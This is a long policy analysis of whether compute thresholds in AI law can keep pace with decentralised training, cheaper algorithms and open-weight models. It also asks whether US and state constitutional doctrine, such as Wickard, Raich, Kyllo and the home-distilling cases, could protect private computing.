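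Developers can shrink the messages further by leaving out small changes. In Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, with 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. Compared with sending all 4,096 at 32 bits, each message is smaller by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each site records what it leaves out of a message and adds it to later ones. The Covenant sites trained alone for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange results. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model about a seventh of the size, the exchange took more than eight minutes after every 38 minutes of training.

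DiLoCo still requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model, so a site with a single gaming card can't help train a large one. The company Pluralis avoids this by splitting the model across computers. Each holds a few layers and passes its results to a computer that holds the next few. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, the results for one passage of text would normally come to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed its model to shrink these results to about a hundredth of that size.

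When a model is split this way, the connections between computers delay training less as the model grows. Doubling the width of each layer doubles the data that passes between computers but quadruples the calculation each computer does.

### Distributed and decentralised training

A large company can use the same methods to connect its own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) therefore separates two situations that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and no central body coordinates the work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents the newest version of DiLoCo as a way to do distributed training across distant data centres.

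No project has yet fully met the second definition, as Kryś and colleagues acknowledge. Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026 and let anyone with suitable hardware take part, but it kept a lot of control over the run. Its server checked every computer that applied, assigned it to a stage of the model, and issued a credential that the computer had to renew regularly. The first and last stages ran only on Pluralis's own machines, so an order to the company to switch them off would have stopped the training.

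A law that places duties on the coordinator would therefore work for the decentralised projects that exist today. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network, in which contributors' computers organise themselves, might leave officials with nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to stop a run. They also see benefits in decentralised training, which could spread control of AI beyond a few companies and let people contribute private data to a model without handing the data over.

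### The record so far

The table uses the standard formula for training compute, except for Pluralis-8B, where the developers measured the total. For Covenant-72B, the formula gives

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

| Run | Year | Parameters | FLOP | Hardware and contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s from approved contributors |
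| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable gaming or professional card |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in five data centres |

More compute has not always produced a better model. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24% on MMLU, compared with INTELLECT-1's 33%. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%.

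Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on nearly twice as much data. Decentralised training can therefore produce a competent model, though years behind the leaders. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but called it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

The table leaves out INTELLECT-2 because it was a different kind of training run. Prime Intellect took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further with reinforcement learning. More than 800 contributing machines generated the model's attempts at problems. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause.

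No larger pooled run seems to have finished since Covenant-72B. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped after two days because of the cost. By then they had done about as much training as one RTX 5090 could do in three months. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the run as a test of the system rather than a complete training run. The network behind Covenant-72B has planned a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), but a model it produced between June and August 2026 had only 10 billion parameters. Teutonic explains that participants competed to improve that model one after another, so they were not pooling their hardware for a single run.

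### How much of the hardware was personal

Almost none of the hardware in the largest runs could have come from someone's home. INTELLECT-1 used H100s. Each Covenant site needed at least eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Anyone could join Covenant in principle, but Cruz points out that almost no one could afford to. About 17 sites contributed to each round of training, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They earned rewards through a blockchain, so an exemption limited to unpaid hobbyists would probably not cover them.

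Smaller projects have used consumer hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a training run that took volunteers 22 days and would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Before Pluralis-8B, Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards.

Pluralis-8B came closest to a large training run on gaming cards. Contributors supplied 330 machines over 40 days, but only about 60 took part at any one time. Of the 330 machines, 55% had gaming cards (RTX 4090s or 5090s), and the rest had professional or data-centre cards. The share with gaming cards fell during the run, to about 40% in late June.

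Many of these gaming cards were probably not in ordinary gaming computers. Pluralis required at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, while a gaming computer usually has between 16 and 64. The median machine had 504 gigabytes, which is typical of a server. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own, and just the ones running the first and last stages provided 30% of the network's rated speed.

The network kept training even though contributors' machines left 607 times during the run. For each unit of rated computing speed, it still processed 63% as much text as a conventional H100 cluster would have. But the run totaled only 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, which twelve RTX 5090s could do in a year.

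A single laboratory can reach more than half of that total using only gaming cards. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports using RTX 5090s to train 2-billion-parameter models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The best of them cost less than $6,900 in computing. At this scale, a hobbyist with a modest budget would gain little from pooling machines.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year. The gap was about 1,000-fold, so catching up would take

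log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would be the middle of 2031.

The institute doubts that the growth will last that long. It thinks the technical problems are solvable, since developers have not yet combined all the available ways to reduce communication. It is less confident that anyone will assemble enough hardware. Leading companies can afford data centres that train more efficiently, so they have little reason to train over the public internet, which leaves such training to smaller companies and volunteers.

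Folding@home shows how much hardware volunteers have provided before. If a network kept up Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days, it would perform

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 40 times the compute of Covenant-72B and twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold. To reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the California and New York laws, the network would have to run for about 16 months. The estimate is generous because Folding@home held that peak only briefly and protein simulations divide into separate pieces more easily than AI training does. Kryś and colleagues caution against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training compute.

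Epoch AI bases its higher estimate on Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment and buildings worth about $30 billion. The same money could pay for an AI data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times the size of Grok 4's. But Bitcoin miners' equipment cannot train AI models, and they bought it because it earns them money. A decentralised AI network would need a comparable way to pay its contributors. From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

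Growth has been slower than the trend since the forecast. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but the largest known run is still Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI published its estimate, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*. One slow year does not show that the trend has ended, since a single well-funded project could restore it.

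Decentralised training matters for regulation even if it never reaches the frontier. Epoch AI points out that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, governments cannot control models that decentralised networks can train. These networks can currently train models using up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and more efficient algorithms may make models trained with that much compute more capable.

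### The cost of adding sites

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more sites join. The sites' copies drift apart while they train alone, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run with N sites needs more compute than a conventional run by a factor of

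1.5^(log₈ N)

For 10,000 sites this is about six. The figure is rough because nobody has tested the method with close to that many.

The 150,000 RTX 5090s that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would therefore not be enough. If owners formed 10,000 groups, each training one copy of the model, it would take about 900,000 cards to match the quality of a conventional run of that size. The cards would also have to run day and night, which few gamers would accept.

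A compute threshold includes this wasted work. If a network of 10,000 sites reached 10²⁶ FLOP, it would come under California's law, although a company could train a model about as good in a single data centre with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would therefore be stricter on the network than on a company with an equally capable model.

### A company with many sites

A well-funded company may be a greater concern than volunteers. It can buy its own chips, install them at several sites and connect the sites with fast private lines, so it does not have to recruit strangers or cope with computers that suddenly go offline.

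A single donor has already supplied the computing for a larger open project than any network has managed. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The project publishes its progress during training, but another wealthy backer could keep a run secret.

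Kryś and colleagues use "compute structuring" to mean dividing a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The name comes from the banking offence of structuring. Low-communication training methods make compute structuring more practical because the parts no longer need fast links to one another.

Compute structuring would not change a developer's duties under today's AI laws, but it would make it harder for officials to discover the total computing used. It is a bigger problem for rules that count only the computing in one data centre or one customer's account. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made data centres identify customers who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* objected that people who want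 to avoid the check could use the published threshold to work out how small to make each part of a training run.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that developers may be able to train large models across multiple clusters that individually don't require registration, so regulators need rules to detect and prevent this.

The largest decentralised training runs so far depended on data-centre chips that few people own, which suggests that computers are not interchangeable for this purpose. Some critics nevertheless think no rules could separate personal computing from industrial-scale AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of the world's networked computers. If Mueller is right, a government would have to regulate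 everyone's computers or give up.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about scattered training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could follow their chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts. Kryś and colleagues agree that chips and export controls on them will remain important, because the new methods change where training can happen without reducing the compute it needs. They are less confident about the cloud companies, which would have to share information to notice a customer who had split a run between them.

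Heim and Pilz's argument is strongest for pre-training. Reinforcement learning needs less communication, because many computers can generate attempts separately and send them to a smaller group that updates the model. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of frontier development, a company could give much of that work to scattered machines, perhaps including gaming cards, and keep the rest in its own data centre. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, but officials would depend on the company's records to know how much of it the outside machines had done.

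## Will a fixed threshold still mark what is dangerous?

Small groups can train more capable models by pooling hardware or by waiting, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train is dangerous today, developers will be able to train an equally dangerous one with far less compute in a few years, and a law that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP will not cover it.

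### Cheaper training

These savings, which researchers call algorithmic progress, come from better model designs, data and training methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Epoch AI estimates a factor of about six, based on comparing the compute used to train leading models with their scores on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number.

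At a threefold yearly gain, a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ after

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The table gives the wait at three rates.

| Compute needed for the same result | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU systemic-risk threshold) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10²² FLOP (four gaming cards for about a year) | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

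These figures depend on two uncertain assumptions: that the rate stays constant, and that methods which save compute in large training runs save as much in small ones.

The estimates differ partly because some measure improvements at the frontier, while others measure how few resources a later developer needs to match an existing model. Matching is easier because the later developer can learn from the first one's work. The second kind of estimate is also more relevant to a regulator, who needs to know how soon other people could reproduce a dangerous model.

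A newer model can fall below a fixed compute threshold and still be more capable than an older model above it. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and scored 126 on the capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 but took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 also roughly matched Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier and took about 86 times as much compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative.

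### Gains that training compute misses

Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to its official compute total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four of them in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

One study found that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses around 14% as much compute as the original training. The study therefore recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold when it uses more than 15% of the original compute. The EU's threshold for people who modify someone else's model is a third of the original compute, more than twice as high.

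Another is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but that compute may not be counted in the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. If regulators corrected for this, they might treat a student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP as if it had used 2 × 10²⁵. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model that Google trained by distillation, took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the largest decentralised run. Epoch AI gives it a score of 120, compared with 122 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which took about 50 times as much compute to train.

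Developers can also enlarge a finished model and continue training it, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute.

The last method is to use more compute for inference, for example by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on some tasks. However, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours on the same hardware.

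*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 in inference today would cost about $1 in three to four years.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for inference when calculating thresholds. This would close a gap, but the rule would be hard to confine to industry, since most people's use of AI is inference. Barnett suggests that monitoring large clusters might be enough if dangerous results require a lot of inference.

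### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Most people will first get a new capability by downloading a model, not by training one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index the open-weight model's parameters became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

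Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

The lag is longer on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their public scores. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released.

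For regulators, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous skills matters more than their average lag. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

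CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months in hacking ability, though it judged the model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The gap may not be shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, a newer version, was six to seven months behind.

### What fits on one gaming card

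The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a gaming card has. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated that one such card, the RTX 5090, could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at roughly four bits each, while leaving some memory for the text being processed. It compared the best models of that size with the frontier on four measures. The average lag ranged from 6.3 months on a combined index to 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

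No equally careful measurement seems to have appeared since. Epoch AI warned that the practical lag might be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using models of 27 to 35 billion parameters in a small software business. The professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis could not trust the models to work unsupervised because they got stuck in loops and made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

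A computer with limited memory can sometimes still run a larger model. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports that a program ran a 1.5-terabyte model on a machine using 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly.

Training even these smaller models at home is still impractical. Qwen2.5-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fits easily on a gaming card, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One such card, the RTX 5090, would take about 600 years to do that much computation.

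### Barnett's case for acting on training

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments wanting to restrain dangerous AI have to do so before anyone trains it. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Officials could monitor the few sites able to train one, but if someone released the finished model, officials would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it.

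Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a government could not prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy. The leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips along with saved versions from earlier stages.

Barnett's plan builds on Scher and colleagues' proposal, which includes a hardware limit of 16 H100s. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training cheaper. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or greatly help someone build another model that could. This would include models that automate AI research, which could also speed up algorithmic progress.

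The plan leaves gaming computers alone only while they cannot train a dangerous model. Barnett expects that if algorithmic progress continues unchecked, controls based on compute will eventually become unworkable, for example when a single consumer graphics card can train such a model. They could begin to fail earlier, since many people can afford several cards.

This is why the plan restricts research. Officials might track leading AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks a restriction like this would be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months. The restriction would protect home computers by limiting what people may study, but it would work poorly once AI systems could do the research themselves.

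Barnett acknowledges that nobody can tell in advance exactly what a model will be able to do or how widely hardware can safely spread, and concludes that governments should act early. But this argument does not establish a safe level, and the same uncertainty could justify almost any threshold, including one that a hobbyist could cross.

### Do older capabilities still matter?

One reply is that the best models keep improving too. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By the time hobbyists can run today's best model, companies and governments will have better ones. That helps where safety depends on staying ahead, as when a bank uses AI to find flaws in its software before criminals do. It helps much less with a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus, because the instructions are just as harmful when a more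 capable model exists.

Defences may also improve before a capability spreads. AISI calls this lag "preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

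The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. But polls of individuals would miss many attacks on companies, and the last one was in September. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so attackers could learn about the flaws before users were protected.

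### Lower the threshold or hold it?

Governments can also update a threshold, and the European Commission can do so without new legislation. But suppose the Commission had wanted 10²⁵ FLOP to keep marking the same capability from mid-2024, when the EU adopted the Act, to mid-2026. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, it would have had to lower the threshold to

10²⁵ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP

One RTX 5090 would take more than a century to reach that level, but a university laboratory with 64 H100s could do it in about four months, and the largest decentralised run has already passed it. Lowering a threshold therefore affects laboratories, start-ups and volunteer networks well before it affects people at home.

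If California lowered its threshold at the same rate, the law would next reach home users. The legislature would have to cut the threshold by five-sixths every year, and after four years it would be 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, which thirty gaming cards could perform in a year. About a year later, it would be low enough to cover the hobbyist with four cards.

If California kept its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP instead, hobbyists would remain free, but so would developers of increasingly capable models. After four years at the same rate, a developer just below the threshold could match a model that would take

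10²⁶ × 6⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

with today's methods, or about 260 times the compute of Grok 4. The MTOPS limits on computers did not present this dilemma in the same form, because officials kept raising them and so freed more people each time. An AI threshold that tracks a fixed level of danger has to fall.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to make the leading companies publish safety reports, it can stay where it is as long as those companies train above it. If it is meant to prevent anyone from building a particular dangerous capability, it has to fall as training becomes cheaper, unless lawmakers switch to another test, such as the size of the developer.

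The effect of a lower threshold also depends on the duties that come with it. A start-up newly covered by the law could probably cope with a short report, but a licence requirement might stop its work altogether. Governments can raise a threshold they have set too low but cannot recall a published model. That is a reason to lower thresholds early for the most dangerous capabilities, and to keep the duties light for small developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

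## Could a constitution protect private computing?

If lawmakers lowered a compute threshold until it covered home computers, the owners could ask a court to strike the law down. In the United States, they could argue that Congress had no power to pass it or that it violated a constitutional right. No court has ruled on a law of this kind, and the closest cases concern wheat, cannabis and whisky.

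### Wheat and cannabis grown for private use

Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. One is the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has held that this power can cover things people produce at home and never sell.

In the early 1940s, federal law limited how much wheat each farm could grow, to keep prices up. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had an allotment of 11.1 acres but sowed 23 and harvested 239 excess bushels. The penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11. Filburn argued that wheat he fed to his animals or ground into flour for his family had nothing to do with interstate commerce.

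In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court ruled unanimously against Filburn, a farmer who grew wheat for his own use. A farmer who does this buys less wheat, and if many farmers do the same, demand falls across the country. Filburn's own effect on the market was trivial, but the Court considered it together with that of every farmer in the same position, an approach known as the aggregation principle.

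Unlike a bank totaling one customer's cash deposits, the aggregation principle adds up the acts of strangers, but only to decide whether Congress may regulate them. In Wickard v. Filburn, Filburn still paid a penalty only on his own wheat.

The Court applied the principle to cannabis in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Diane Monson had grown six plants for her own medical use, which California allowed, and federal agents destroyed them. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could ban even cultivation like hers. Congress had a rational basis for thinking that some home-grown cannabis would leak into the illegal interstate market, and the government did not have to prove that Monson's had done so.

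The commerce power has limits. In 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools, because having a gun in a particular place is not an economic activity. Someone who trains a model at home purely to study it could argue that this is not economic either. But in *Raich* the Court treated growing a crop for personal use as economic, and a home-trained model can replace a paid subscription much as Filburn's wheat replaced wheat from the market. The owner can also send the model to another state in minutes. Congress could therefore probably regulate even a hobbyist with four gaming cards, and it could repeal any federal exemption for home users.

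### The home distilling case

Congress has also used its power to tax to regulate what people do at home. Since the 1860s, federal law has banned distilling spirits in a home or in a connected shed or yard. The allowances for home-made beer and wine do not cover spirits. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The Hobby Distillers Association, which has about 1,300 members, and four of those members challenged the federal ban on home distilling in 2023. One of the four, Scott McNutt, already made fuel alcohol legally in a shed 261 feet from his house and wanted to make spirits to drink. In a 2024 ruling reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a federal judge in Texas held that the ban exceeded both the taxing power and the commerce power. On appeal, the government defended the ban only as a way to protect the tax on spirits.

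The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the distillers on 10 April 2026. Judge Edith Jones reasoned that the ban raises no revenue because it stops people from making spirits the government could tax. If Congress could ban whatever might conceal taxable activity at home, she wrote, it could also outlaw home businesses and remote work. She mentioned an alternative that Congress considered in 1867, a tax on each still's capacity.

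Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban in *Ream v. Department of the Treasury*, according to Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* (2026). Judge Raymond Kethledge's opinion relied on history, noting that stills are easy to hide in homes and that a congressional committee had estimated in 1867 that at least seven-eighths of the country's spirits escaped the tax. He rejected the suggestion that this reasoning would let Congress tax bread and then ban home baking, because bakers had no comparable record of evading a tax.

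The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear *Department of Justice v. McNutt*, which reviews the Fifth Circuit's ruling (CBS News, *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor at home*, 2026). The question is whether the ban on distilling in certain places, including homes, is "necessary and proper for carrying into execution" Congress's power to tax. The case was still before the Court on 1 December, according to *Home Liquor Tax Case Bubbles Up at U.S. Supreme Court* (Brown, 2026).

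The question does not mention the commerce power. Ream, the plaintiff in the Sixth Circuit case, filed a separate petition asking the Court to overrule *Raich*. The Department of Justice replied that neither lower court in that case had considered the issue, and that the government no longer relied on the commerce power in either case. A victory for McNutt would therefore leave *Wickard* and *Raich* in place, and Congress could still use them to justify a law on home computing.

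For now, the injunction in the Texas case protects McNutt, the other plaintiffs and the association's members. Husch Blackwell describes the ban as unenforceable in the Fifth Circuit's three states. That goes further than the injunction, although federal trial judges there must follow the appeals court's reasoning.

A law on AI training could copy the distilling ban by moving the activity out of homes and into buildings that officials can inspect. Barnett's plan to put large clusters in monitored data centres has a similar purpose. If the government wins, Congress might try to tax training compute and then ban training at home to protect the tax. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would give the ban little support, because a new tax would have no history of evasion.

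The Department of Justice also relies on *Felsenheld v. United States*, a 1902 tobacco case. Congress had required tobacco packages to contain nothing but tobacco, and the Supreme Court did not insist on an exception for objects too small to affect the tax. Under that reasoning, Congress does not have to include a de minimis exemption when it regulates something within its power.

### Finding a computer inside a house

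Officials often learn about private activity without entering anyone's home. In the Texas case, the government admitted that it had identified home distillers from still manufacturers' customer records. It could look for owners of powerful graphics cards in the same way.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits how officials can look inside a home. In 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his house in Oregon. They scanned the house from a car parked on the street, using a thermal imager, which showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

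In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search and so needed a warrant. The ruling covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home that officials could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

Graphics cards turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the comparison with home training is close. Four RTX 5090s at full load give off about

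4 × 575 = 2,300 watts

A thermal image might show that a room is warm, but not whether the cause is AI training, a video game or a heater. Under *Kyllo*, officials would normally need a warrant to take the image. That protection may be weakening, because thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars and a court might decide that they are in general public use.

The ruling also left officials free to use electricity bills. American courts have generally let the government obtain, without a warrant, records that people share with a business such as a bank. In 2018 the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location. The same year, a federal appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it collected electricity readings taken every 15 minutes, because they reveal what people do at home. The court found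 the search reasonable because the city's utility was not looking for crimes. A regulator that used such readings to find illegal training runs would have more trouble showing that its search was reasonable.

Chips that report their location could raise the same issue. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court held that agents conducted a search when they monitored a hidden radio beeper while it was inside a private house.

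Businesses have less protection. Officials can inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Data centres are not among them. A legislature could still require inspections of data centres, as long as owners could usually take objections to a neutral decision-maker first. Officials could therefore inspect the same rack of chips more easily in a data centre than in a home.

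*Kyllo* limits how officials gather evidence but does not make the activity inside the house legal. If officials had good reason to suspect an illegal training run, they could get a warrant and seize the computer. But they could not scan a whole street to see which houses were warm, so a ban on home training would depend heavily on records from shops, utilities and the coordinators of shared runs.

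### Cannabis at home in Alaska

A state constitution can protect the activity itself. In 1972, Alaska's voters added an explicit right to privacy to their constitution. Irwin Ravin, a lawyer whom police had caught with cannabis, used that right to challenge the state's ban on possession.

In *Ravin v. State* (1975), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the right to privacy protects adults who possess cannabis at home for personal use. The court found no general right to use cannabis, but it considered privacy strongest in the home and required the state to show a close and substantial connection between the ban and a legitimate purpose. It found the evidence that adults harmed others by using cannabis at home too weak to meet that test. The ruling did not protect selling cannabis, using it in public or driving under its influence.

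The right was harder to remove than a statutory exemption would have been. In 1990 Alaskans voted to make all cannabis possession a crime again. A state appeals court held in 2003 that the vote could not override *Ravin* for people with less than four ounces at home, because an ordinary law cannot repeal a constitutional right.

A court that applied the same reasoning to computers would probably protect an adult who trained a model at home for private use. It might not protect someone who sold the model, published it or lent a graphics card to a volunteer network, because these activities have effects outside the home. European judges have drawn a similar boundary around household activity in data-protection law.

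The protection would also depend on how much harm home computing could do. In 1978 the Alaska Supreme Court refused to extend *Ravin* to cocaine, which it considered more dangerous than cannabis. A state could defend a ban on home training by showing that people could now train dangerous models at home, and cheaper training methods would make this easier to show. The privacy right would be strongest today, when home training is mostly harmless and nobody is trying to ban it.

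### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's constitution also has an explicit privacy right, but legislators relied on its rights to property and free expression when Montana became the first state to pass a right-to-compute law, in April 2025.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state and local restrictions on privately owning or using computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to achieve a compelling government interest. This resembles strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Under that test, the government must have an interest of the highest order and show that no less restrictive measure would protect it.

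The Act lists four examples of such an interest:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk-management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances caused by data-centre buildings

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* uses nearly the same test and definitions as the Montana law. ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, is a conservative organisation that writes model bills for state legislators. Its version leaves out a section of the Montana law that requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk-management policy.

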